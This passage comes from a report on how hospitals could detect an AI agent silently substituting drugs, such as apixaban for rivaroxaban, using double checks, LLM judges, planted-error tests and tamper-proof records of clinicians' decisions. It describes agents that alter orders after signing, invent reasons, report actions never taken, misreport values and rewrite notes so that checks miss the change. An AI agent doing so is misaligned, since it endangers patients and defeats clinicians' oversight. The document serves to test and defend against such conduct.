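An earlier trial suggests that the benefit of a second checker depends on the type of error. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 43 pairs of emergency and critical care nurses treated a simulated patient with sepsis. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose for the patient's weight.

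Nurses found the wrong vial in 54% of single checks and in every double check. They found the wrong dose in 9% of single checks and 33% of double checks. Both double-check rates are higher than the formula predicts (79% and 17%), possibly because nurses who work together can talk through a doubt. The trial was small, though, and NursingCenter (2019), a nursing education site, reports that the improvement on the dosing error was not statistically significant.

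Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, argue that finding the two errors took different kinds of thinking. They define a check as comparing information from two sources, such as a vial's label and the prescription. That comparison is enough to find a wrong vial, but to find the wrong dose, a nurse had to judge the order using their own knowledge, which the paper calls a plausibility review. The researchers think this explains most of the difference between the two errors, though the single-check and double-check scenarios also used different drugs.

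A plausibility review could therefore catch the hydralazine but would miss the rivaroxaban swap, even if the pharmacist thought harder about the order.

Checkers also tend to find errors in the things their instructions tell them to compare. ISMP cites a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse found 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that told the nurse to verify the patient's identifiers. Patient Safety Solutions reports that a general reminder to "think critically" had almost no effect in the same experiment.

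### Double-checking on real wards

Second checks on hospital wards are rarely independent. Westbrook and her colleagues followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, but only 36 (1%) received one. For 92.5% of the 3,563 doses, the nurses shared information during the check, for example by naming the drug before the second nurse looked at it.

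Where policy required a double check, errors occurred in 72 of every 100 doses that received one and in 71 of every 100 that did not. These figures include every departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except for timing, so they include many minor errors. There was still no significant association between double-checking and errors after adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards.

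Double checks looked more useful when nurses chose to do them. A second check was optional under the policy for 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one on 416 of them. Errors occurred in 29% of these double-checked doses, compared with 37% of those that one nurse checked alone. Nurses may have asked for a second check when they were unsure, which is when it could help most. But nurses who ask for one may also be more careful in general.

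Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, disagrees and counts both studies that measured effectiveness as favourable.

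Hospitals may lose little by dropping mandatory double checks. Westbrook cites a study of a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them for high-risk drugs. The researchers found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 patients. In Britain, *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) describes a study of whether hospitals can feasibly remove unnecessary double checks.

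Westbrook concludes that nurses should decide when a second check is worthwhile, but ISMP still recommends independent checks for a few high-risk drugs and tasks. The ward data support dropping routine double checks, in which nurses check together. They provide little evidence about truly independent checks, because nurses almost never did them. In the simulation, independent checks helped experienced nurses, but nurses told the researchers that such checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

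*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a documented double check may not have been independent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Two signatures on a dose, or on an agent's order, are therefore weak evidence that two people checked it.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

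A hospital could also use a second language model, perhaps from a different company, to review an agent's orders. But the second model adds much less than a fully independent check if both models tend to make the same mistakes, and the evidence suggests that they often do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

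#### Counting independent votes

Researchers can use the correlation between models' errors to calculate an "effective" number of independent models. If k models make errors with an average correlation of r, the effective number is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). Nine models therefore count as nine if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if they always fail together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one. Human annotators were more independent, scoring 4.0 to 5.8 on the same measure across three sets of items. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people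 had chosen, so on ambiguous items a model's "error" may have been a reasonable reading.

Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Using top models from different companies barely helped, since they shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Adjusting for how hard weaker models found each item hardly changed the correlation, so the cause is unclear.

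Top models shared few errors with smaller, weaker ones. Adding five small models to six top ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached by themselves.

#### Voting or asking

A hospital could ask the clinician, who knows the right answer, whenever the models disagree, rather than taking a majority vote. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A weak model that often disagrees with the agent could therefore be useful as an alarm, even if counting its vote would make the final answer worse. Clinicians would get more false alarms, though, and a panel of 15 would probably produce too many.

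*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and combined some of them into four groups of three. When the models answered from memory, all three members of a group chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions. On average, a group's majority answer was no better than its best member's answer.

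A short explanation written by a clinician raised the models' average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%, a far larger gain than came from adding models. The clinicians wrote the explanations knowing the correct answers, so the result is an upper limit. Even so, it suggests that a hospital adding a second model should spend more effort on giving it the clinician's own words than on choosing which company's model to use.

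None of these studies measured shared mistakes on medication orders. Such overlap probably matters most for slips, since a second model with an accurate record of the decision could spot a deliberate change without special skill.

#### Clinicians and models together

People and models fail for different reasons, so a clinician and a model might catch more of each other's errors than two models would. Some cases are still hard for both. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), all five AI systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight of 150 cases. In seven of those eight, every physician who answered was also wrong.

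Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) note in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that software engineers encountered this problem decades ago. In a 1986 experiment, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for others.

Any independence can also disappear once one party sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 diagnostic cases in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first.

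They propose that hospitals have clinicians and the model work through the same cases separately, then compare the share that both get wrong with the product of their error rates. In their invented example, clinicians err on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.71%. An observed rate of 1.5% would be about twice that.

Showing independence takes a lot of data, because joint errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. At the error rates in their example, a truly independent pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Most hospitals could more easily start by finding out which documents each check reads and whether an agent can write to them.

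## Testing the checks with planted errors

Hospitals usually track medication errors through incident reports, which staff file when they notice that something has gone wrong. Staff can't report a silent substitution they don't notice, so a hospital with no reports may have had no substitutions or may have missed every one. Testers can avoid this problem by planting known errors under safe conditions and counting how many each check finds.

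### What incident reports leave out

In *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), Westbrook, Li and colleagues audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney teaching hospitals and found 12,567 prescribing errors. Staff had filed incident reports for about 1.2 in every 1,000 of these errors. Of the 539 errors likely to harm a patient, staff had detected 118 and reported about seven. The hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate, so using report counts to compare the hospitals' error rates would have ranked them in the wrong order.

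Hospitals also fail to record many events that do harm patients. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), traced such events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 events were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear. Staff had not considered 46% of the missing events to be harm. If the patient who was switched to rivaroxaban had a nosebleed, staff would probably see a known side effect of anticoagulants and have no reason to report an error.

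Staff can also struggle to recognise errors that arise in the software. Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, interviewed 25 staff in a Sydney health district about errors that were unlikely with paper charts, such as picking the wrong dose from a drop-down menu. Some said nurses found these errors hard to detect because they had to distinguish the intended prescription from the recorded one. In an earlier study they cite, staff had detected only 13% of 493 such errors before researchers looked for them.

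A chart auditor would find nothing wrong with a rivaroxaban order that is correctly dosed and agrees with the notes, even if the clinician had chosen a different drug. Testers who plant the swap know which drug the clinician chose, so they can tell whether a check missed it. The Leapfrog test and the nurse simulation both planted errors, but neither measured whether anyone would notice a reasonable order that differed from the clinician's decision.

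### Planting errors in an agent's work

The closest experiment so far tested AI reviewers. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Neda Ghafouri of the University of Central Florida planted errors in the work of clinical agents and asked other language models to judge whether each piece of work was safe.

Ghafouri began with two agents working in MedAgentBench, a simulated health record with 100 patient profiles. Each run consists of a task, the agent's reasoning, its requests to the record, the record's responses and a final answer. The agents often failed, so Ghafouri kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Where no suitable run existed, Ghafouri scripted a correct one, adding 56 for a total of 193. Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these runs, each with one error of known type and location.

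Six judges assessed the correct and flawed versions separately. Counting only the errors they caught would have been misleading, because a judge that flags everything catches every error. Ghafouri therefore used a paired score:

paired score = share of flawed runs flagged − share of their correct versions flagged

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing or guesses.

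The judges' scores depended mostly on how much of the run they saw. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and scored −0.01 on errors that left the answer unchanged. No judge could have done better on those errors, because the text was the same with or without the error. When judges saw the full run, their average score rose to 0.75. Much of the gain came from the record's replies, which added 0.39 to the score from the agent's requests alone.

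Giving the AI judge the agent's reasoning did not improve the judge's overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported clinical values by 0.18. A hospital that uses an AI judge should therefore probably give it the record's replies without the agent's explanation.

The table shows how many errors of each type the rule checker and the average judge caught when they had the full run.

| Planted error | Number | Rule checker | Average AI judge |
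|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 78% |
| Required test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Clinical value misreported | 60 | 70% | 49% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 80% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% |

#### Wrong codes

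The last row is the most relevant to silent substitution. An order identifies a drug, test or referral by a code, and Ghafouri replaced the correct code with another valid one. The rule checker found none of these 60 errors. Its rules covered the patient's identity, required laboratory tests, doses and reported values, and an order for the wrong item can satisfy all of those rules. Prescribing software accepts the rivaroxaban order for much the same reason.

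The judges caught 95% on average, and a majority of them flagged all 60. They could do this because they always had the original task and could compare the order with what the user had asked for. A judge on a ward would need the clinician's own words to make the same comparison.

The 95% is therefore encouraging for cases in which a judge checks an order against an accurate and specific request. It would be less encouraging if the clinician had said only "keep the patient on the blood thinner". The category also includes tests and referrals. Only 34 of the correct runs contained a medication order, and Ghafouri had scripted 32 of those. The medication tasks involved replacing magnesium or potassium, so no judge had to tell two anticoagulants apart.

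#### Other errors the judges missed

The rule checker caught all 60 of the actions that an agent reported but never took, while the judges caught 80%. A program can look for an order that matches the agent's claim, so a hospital does not need a language model to catch this variant.

Misreported values were the hardest errors for the judges. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts that wrongly rated such runs as safe. In nine of them, the judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. A hospital could ask its judge to list every mismatch and let a person decide which ones matter.

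Medical training did not make a judge more reliable. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. Combining all six judges raised the paired score only from 0.81, the best single result, to about 0.85, because the judges largely made the same errors. Combining a majority vote of the judges with the rule checker worked better, catching 97% of the planted errors.

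These results come from one simulated record and short tasks of at most eight rounds. All six judges were open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and stronger commercial models might do better. The server acknowledged orders without saving them, so the experiment could not test an order that changes after signing. Ghafouri planted one error at a time and updated the final answer where it mentioned an altered value, such as a dose. A judge would have less evidence of an error if an agent swapped a drug and also rewrote the patient's notes to match.

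### When success and unsafe outcomes rise together

Testers can also plant faults in the tools an agent uses and watch what the agent does next. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this with a test called MedToolFault, which has six kinds of fault, including out-of-date results, another patient's results, and orders that time out without showing whether they went through. MedGuard is software that sits between the agent and the record. It checks which patient the returned results belong to and looks for an existing order before sending one again.

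A run counted as a safe success if the answer was right, the record contained the required change, and the agent had made no forbidden change, such as a duplicate order or one for the wrong patient. Across nine model configurations, agents without MedGuard failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of faulty runs, even on tasks they could complete when the tools worked. On the same tasks, MedGuard raised the safe success rate by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

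MedGuard did not always reduce unsafe outcomes. Each configuration had 202 runs that combined a fault with a task requiring a change to the record. With MedGuard, the number of these runs that ended in an unsafe state fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B but rose from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini's rate of safe success across all faulty runs also rose, from 6.7% to 14.1%. Both can rise because an agent can also fail by doing nothing, and one that recovers from a fault and carries on has more chances to place both right and wrong orders.

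The reverse happened with Qwen3.5-9B on a set of extra tasks. Its unsafe outcomes fell from 12 to zero out of 435, but its successes also fell, from 481 to 297 out of 732. Zhan and colleagues found that MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a generic one. The agent then kept repeating invalid requests and never placed the order.

A hospital's test should therefore report how often the apixaban patient gets apixaban, how often another drug, and how often no anticoagulant. A safeguard that halved rivaroxaban orders by leaving more patients with no anticoagulant order could be worse than no safeguard.

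MedGuard is also less reliable in conditions that would occur in a busy hospital. When a completed order took time to appear in the record, all four models tested with MedGuard failed in all 60 runs. The models were small, with at most about 20 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the agents that hospitals buy.

### Too many warnings

A check that performs well on planted errors may still be hard to use on a ward, where nearly all orders are correct. Gemma 3 27B, one of Ghafouri's two best judges, caught 85% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct runs. Pharmacists at Singapore's National University Health System review about 6,600 orders a day. If an agent silently changed one in every 1,000 of those orders, a judge with the same rates would catch about six of the roughly seven changed orders each day and wrongly flag about 200 correct ones.

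| Orders | Number per day | Flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| Silently changed | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Correct | 6,593.4 | 197.8 |
| All | 6,600 | 203.4 |

Only 2.8% of the warnings would be real, though this result depends heavily on the assumed substitution rate. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did.

The hospital may have time to handle 203 warnings a day. If each took two minutes to settle, they would take just under seven hours a day, compared with the 44 or so that the Singapore pharmacists spend on verification. The interruptions are a larger problem, because clinicians would soon learn that nearly all the warnings are false and might start to dismiss them unread.

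False warnings can also lead people to reject a correct drug. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 pharmacists to compare pictures of dispensed pills with a reference picture. Without AI help, they accepted 94.6% of the correctly filled prescriptions. They accepted only 81.2% when an AI tool that didn't show its confidence wrongly advised them to reject a correct one. A warning about a swap is safer if it goes to the clinician who made the decision, because they can settle it by remembering what they decided.

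Hospitals could reduce the burden in several ways, though none of them removes it:

- **Check fewer drugs.** If anticoagulants made up 5% of orders, a judge that checked only those would produce about ten false warnings a day and a real one every three or four days. The share of real warnings would stay at 2.8%.
- **Require two judges to agree.** If their errors were independent, about 45% of warnings would be real and detection would fall to 72%. Judges share many of their errors, so the true share of real warnings would probably be lower.
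- **Lower the false-alarm rate.** For half the warnings to be real at the same detection rate, the judge could flag only about one correct order in 1,200.

### A test a hospital could run

Neither of the two fault-injection experiments involved hospital staff. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old data and small-scale expert ratings. A hospital will have to test its own checks to know whether they would catch a silent substitution.

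A hospital can test its checks with planted errors in a training copy of its record system. Wyatt, Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors*, used such a copy at Mayo Clinic. It looked and worked like the real system, but the patients were fictitious and the orders had no effect. The test records reset every night. Participants also received realistic tasks with no safety risk, so that the planted risks did not stand out. On average, the eight participants dealt with 5.5 of the ten planted risks.

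#### What each participant does

The test has to reproduce whatever information each check would have on a ward, including sources outside the record.

- **Clinicians** read a case, choose a treatment aloud and work on other cases before the agent's draft comes back for signing. Testers need a plausible alternative ready for each likely choice.
- **Pharmacists** verify orders in their usual queue and can message a tester who plays the clinician and answers from a sealed record of the decision.
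- **Reconciliation staff** interview an actor who plays the patient and has a box of apixaban, and can consult a mock community pharmacy record.
- **Prescribing software, barcode scanners and AI judges** process the same orders. A few scans are enough, because the scanner applies the same rule each time. The hospital can run the judge with and without a recording of the clinician's words.

Neither the participants nor the people scoring their responses should know which orders the testers have changed. A swap counts as caught if the participant asks the clinician about it or restores the right drug. If a pharmacist notices the change but assumes that hospital policy permits it, the testers should count a miss and record the reason, because better labelling of permitted swaps might prevent such misses.

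Every case should go through every check, even after one has caught a swap. The hospital can then count the swaps that all the checks missed, without assuming that the checks fail independently.

#### Accurate and altered notes

Testers should randomly assign each case to one of two arms. The agent's notes record the clinician's decision accurately in one arm and hide the change in the other.

| Planted change | Notes in the accurate arm | Notes in the altered arm |
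|---|---|---|
| Rivaroxaban in the draft order | Continue apixaban | Continue rivaroxaban |
| Rivaroxaban in the draft order, with an invented reason | Continue apixaban | Changed to rivaroxaban; patient prefers one tablet a day |
| Order changed to rivaroxaban after signing | Continue apixaban | Continue rivaroxaban |
| No order placed | Continue apixaban; order not yet placed | Apixaban ordered |

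The difference in catch rates between the arms shows how much a check depends on the agent's notes. If pharmacists caught 30% of the swaps with accurate notes and 3% with altered ones, nearly all their success would depend on a document that the agent can write.

Most of the other orders should be correct, so that testers can measure false alarms. Some should be genuine changes, in which the clinician chose rivaroxaban because the patient wanted one tablet a day. The record of a genuine change is identical to the record of a swap with an invented reason. Anyone who reads only the record must therefore score zero on that pair, for the same reason that Ghafouri's judges did when they saw only the final answer. A hospital can predict this result without running a test, and use its staff's time on checks that draw on information outside the record.

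The set should also contain other drug pairs, including easier ones such as hydralazine in place of hydroxyzine. If participants miss even the easier ones, the low score for rivaroxaban may reflect haste or an unfamiliar test system.

#### How many errors to plant

The number depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a detection rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, testers need about

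n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Estimating a detection rate of about 70% to within 5 percentage points requires 323 planted errors. A margin of 10 points requires only 81, which may be enough for each variant. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 20% detection rate in one arm and 10% in the other requires about 200 errors in each arm.

These figures assume that each result is independent, but a careful pharmacist will catch more errors than a hurried one, so each pharmacist's results are correlated. If each pharmacist reviewed 11 planted errors and that correlation were 0.05, the 323 would grow to about 485. Recruiting more pharmacists therefore helps more than giving each one more cases.

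If a check catches all 300 planted errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the check's true miss rate is below about 1%, but it cannot conclude that the check never misses an error.

Hospitals should also decide beforehand what result would be good enough. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose letting an agent's diagnoses through without review only if the lower end of the confidence range, not just the observed accuracy, reaches the target. Under the same rule, a hospital requiring 90% detection would need its check to catch at least 300 of 323 planted errors, or 93%.

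#### Rare errors are harder to find

People miss more errors when errors are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a Boston screening service over nine months. Even with these cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read just the 100 added cases in one sitting, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, but laboratory experiments show the same pattern. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which misses rose fourfold when targets fell from 50% of bags to 1%.

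A short test packed with swaps would therefore make a hospital's staff look better than they are, but testing at realistic rates takes much longer. If 1% of orders contained a planted error, pharmacists would have to review 32,300 orders to see 323 errors, which would take about 270 hours at 30 seconds an order. At 10%, they would need 27 hours. A hospital could run the main test at 10% and a smaller one at 1% to see how far detection falls. The frequency of errors doesn't affect detection by software that assesses each order separately, so testers can give it as many errors as they like.

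Participants also improve with practice. Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues tested 116 trainee doctors on simulated intensive-care records with 14 planted safety issues each (*Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, 2014). On their first attempt, the trainees found about 39% of the issues, and only 21% of the trainees noticed that an antibiotic dose was wrong for the patient's kidneys. The 25 who returned for a second case, after the researchers had shown them what they missed, improved from about 40% to 63%. This improvement is a good reason to use the test for training, but the hospital should take its detection rate from first attempts.

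#### Patient safety and staff consent

Testers should not plant swaps in real patients' records. A nurse could give the drug before anyone stopped the order, and a false entry could stay in the chart. The training copy also has to be cut off from dispensing cabinets, pharmacy labels, billing and messages to real wards. Testers who build cases from real charts need to remove identifying details first.

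A later test could plant cases in live work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. They gave the planted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from official reporting. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal result learned that the case was a test. A hospital could likewise add fictitious patients to the pharmacists' live queue and block dispensing for them. These cases would still take pharmacists' time away from real patients, so they should arrive slowly and stop when the pharmacy is under pressure.

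Staff can agree to a test without knowing what is in it. All 14 radiologists gave written consent in advance, and none reported recognising a planted case. Stephenson and colleagues gave trainees an information sheet instead, because their ethics board considered the risk minimal and did not require formal consent. For a medication test, staff could learn beforehand that some records will contain safety problems, but learn only afterwards that the problems were swapped drugs, since knowing this earlier would lead them to look for swaps. Wyatt and colleagues made participation voluntary and shared only totals outside the hospital. Managers should also promise not to use individual scores for discipline, since staff who fear for their jobs may query every order and so raise both the detection rate and the number of false alarms.

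#### What simulated cases cannot measure

Simulated patients leave out some of the ways people catch errors. A ward pharmacist may have known the real patient for a week, and a nurse may remember the ward round. An actor with a box of apixaban provides only part of that information. But participants who know they are in a study may read more carefully than they would at the end of a shift, and volunteers may already be more careful than their colleagues. This extra care seems likely to raise detection rates more than the missing information lowers them, so hospitals should treat the rates for staff as optimistic.

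The testers also choose the swaps, and a real agent might make different ones, perhaps when a file will not open or the record loads slowly. Testers could add such cases by planting tool faults, as Zhan and colleagues did, and keeping whatever orders the agent then writes.

A planted-error test measures what share of swaps the checks would miss, but it cannot show how often the hospital's agent makes them. To learn that, the hospital would have to compare a sample of real orders with a record, not made by the agent, of what the clinicians decided.

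## Redesigns and the evidence for each

Seven changes could help hospitals catch silent substitutions or limit their harm. One is to keep clinicians' decisions where the agent cannot reach them, so that the hospital can compare every order, rather than a sample, with what the clinician decided. No published study seems to have tested any of the seven changes on silent substitutions, so the last column of the table gives the kind of evidence that exists for related errors.

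| Redesign | Variants of the apixaban swap it could catch | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the decision and compare the order with it | All five, if the clinician named the drug | Recordings of patients, or an extra tap | Indirect evidence |
| Have the clinician supply the indication | None, though it helps with hydralazine | One more field per order | A trial, mostly on doses |
| Show pharmacists source data and label agent-written text | Those in which a source still shows apixaban | New screens, and labels that staff may stop noticing | Argument |
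| Give agents their own account, let them only draft, and log changes | Alteration after signing | More orders to sign again | Argument |
| Compare with data the agent does not write | Most, if someone asks about the difference | Staff time | Trials of reconciliation; diversion cases |
| Measure afterwards | Swaps that someone reversed, or that happen often | Analysts' time | Indirect evidence |
| Release autonomy in stages | None directly, but fewer patients face the risk | Physicians' time | A pilot outside hospitals |

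### A record of the decision that the agent cannot edit

Suppose the admitting clinician says "continue the apixaban" on the ward round. The hospital stores the recording, or a drug name that the clinician taps on a phone, where the agent can read it but not change it. Separate software converts the drug name to a standard code and compares it with the code on the order, both when the clinician signs the order and whenever anyone changes it. The software also looks for a matching order an hour or two after the decision, in case the agent never placed one.

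If the codes differ, the clinician sees both drug names and picks one. The comparison doesn't use the notes, so an invented reason cannot affect the result.

Ghafouri's AI judges caught 95% of wrong codes because they had the original request to compare with the order. Simpler software can make a similar comparison. Lester, Tu and colleagues (2020) tested such software in *Detecting Potential Medication Selection Errors During Outpatient Pharmacy Processing of Electronic Prescriptions*, using records from a US mail-order pharmacy, where staff read an electronic prescription and select a product to match it. The software looked up the prescribed drug and the selected product in RxNorm, a public catalogue that gives one code to all products with the same ingredient, strength and form.

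The codes matched in 99.9% of 527,009 pairs. Of the 550 mismatches, three involved a different drug and one a different strength. In one pair, the prescription was for the antidepressant venlafaxine and the pharmacy's record listed levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The other 546 were mostly minor differences, such as the number of tablets in a pack.

Fewer than 1% of the warnings mattered, but false warnings were rare, at about one per 1,000 prescriptions. At that rate, the 6,600 orders that Singapore's pharmacists review each day would produce about seven false warnings, compared with roughly 200 from an AI judge as accurate as Ghafouri's. Lester and colleagues suggest turning off the warning for a harmless drug pair once a pharmacist has dismissed it, which would have cut the 550 warnings to 94. A hospital should not do this for apixaban and rivaroxaban, because after one clinician approved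 a swap between them, the same swap could trigger no warning for the next patient.

The mail-order pharmacy compared two coded entries, but a hospital would often start from speech. If the clinician says only "keep the patient on the blood thinner", the software has no drug name to code and should prompt the clinician for one, or take it from a home medication list that the agent did not compile. If the software transcribes "hydroxyzine" as "hydralazine", it could confirm the same mistake by the agent. Showing the clinician the transcribed name would help, as would using different speech software from the agent's.

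Keeping recordings means asking patients for consent and protecting sensitive conversations. Having clinicians tap a drug name instead avoids this, but picking apixaban from a list is already much of the work of ordering it. Hospitals could ask for the tap only for drugs where a wrong choice does the most harm, such as anticoagulants, insulin and opioids. The store would also have to show who made each decision, since a consultant and a junior doctor may give different instructions.

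### An indication from the clinician

If a clinician orders hydralazine and enters "itching" as the reason, software can check the drug against that reason alone and flag the mismatch, even if the patient also has high blood pressure, which hydralazine treats.

The supporting evidence comes from the trial by Feather and colleagues, in which nearly all the benefit was better dosing. Listing atrial fibrillation as the indication would not reveal the rivaroxaban swap.

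This works only if the clinician supplies the indication. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes software that tries to infer it. The inferred indication matched the documented one in 252 of 284 prescriptions (88.7%) for the group of anticoagulants that includes apixaban and rivaroxaban. Even a perfect match would add no protection if an agent had written the documentation.

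### What the pharmacist sees

Pharmacists have too little time to search the chart, so a redesigned screen would put the most useful sources beside the order. For the apixaban patient, these would be the clinician's words, the community pharmacy's last supply and the last dose given. The screen would also label any text an agent wrote and link it to its source. If "patient prefers one tablet a day" were labelled as agent-written but had no link to anything the patient said, the pharmacist would have a reason to message the clinician.

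Utah requires a simple version of this label outside hospitals. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send any renewal to one of the company's physicians. In the pilot's second stage, the company must track how often they do so. Those figures could show whether pharmacists act on the label, but measuring how much difference it makes would require unlabelled renewals for comparison.

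Nobody appears to have tested whether labels help pharmacists catch wrong drugs. If agents write most notes, staff will see the label so often that they will probably stop noticing it. A label that appears only when the agent's text has no source, or contradicts one, should hold their attention longer. Placing the pharmacy record beside the order is the more promising part of the redesign because it gives the pharmacist new information in the few seconds available.

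### Separate accounts, drafts and provenance

Giving an agent its own account keeps its actions separate in the audit log and allows it to have narrower permissions than the clinician. If the account can only create drafts, the record's server will reject any attempt to activate an order. The server should also cancel the clinician's signature whenever the drug, dose, route or frequency changes. If an agent changed a signed apixaban order to rivaroxaban, the clinician would then have to sign the order again.

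This rule closes the gap after signing but does not prevent a clinician from signing a wrong draft without reading it. It also creates work, because pharmacists often adjust signed orders under approved protocols. Hospitals could exempt those pharmacists by role and apply the rule to every change an agent makes.

Technical standards for recording authorship, or provenance, already exist. FHIR, the format in which many record systems exchange data, has a provenance record with fields for who or what created an entry, when, on whose behalf and from which sources. An order could therefore have one provenance record showing that an agent drafted it from a visit recording and another showing that the clinician signed it. FHIR also distinguishes proposals from orders, so a server can accept proposals from an agent but refuse orders. HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, has a code for information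 that an AI system asserted.

US requirements are less detailed than the standard allows. Version 3 of the federal core data set, which certified record systems use for exchange, includes the author's organisation and the time of an entry, but not whether software wrote it. A label marking a note as written by software could therefore be lost when the note is sent to another hospital.

The server should fill in the authorship record from the login, because if it accepted the record from the agent, the agent would be writing its own. Only argument supports this group of changes, but the argument is strong for altered orders, since cancelling the signature works however plausible the new order looks.

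### Evidence from outside the record

Reconciliation already draws on sources the agent does not write. The Utah agreement shows how software could do some of this work at lower cost. The patient photographs the pill bottle or its label, and the system matches the name, drug and dose. It then queries Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the request goes to a physician.

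For the apixaban patient, both sources would show apixaban regardless of what was in the notes. A hospital could run the same two lookups at admission, before the agent sees the chart, and store the results out of its reach. Someone would still have to ask the clinician about any difference, and the lookups would not help with treatments started in hospital.

Patients can also check whether the reason given for a medication change was invented. A printed card or text message could read: "Your blood thinner has changed from apixaban to rivaroxaban because you asked for one tablet a day. Is this right?" Cards and texts cost little, but no trial cited here has measured how many patients would spot a false reason.

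Laboratory tests are less useful. The usual test for these anticoagulants measures how strongly they block a clotting protein called factor Xa. Both drugs block it, so the test can show that a patient has taken neither but cannot by itself tell them apart. Hospitals also rarely order it for patients on standard doses.

#### Drugs that staff replaced or diverted

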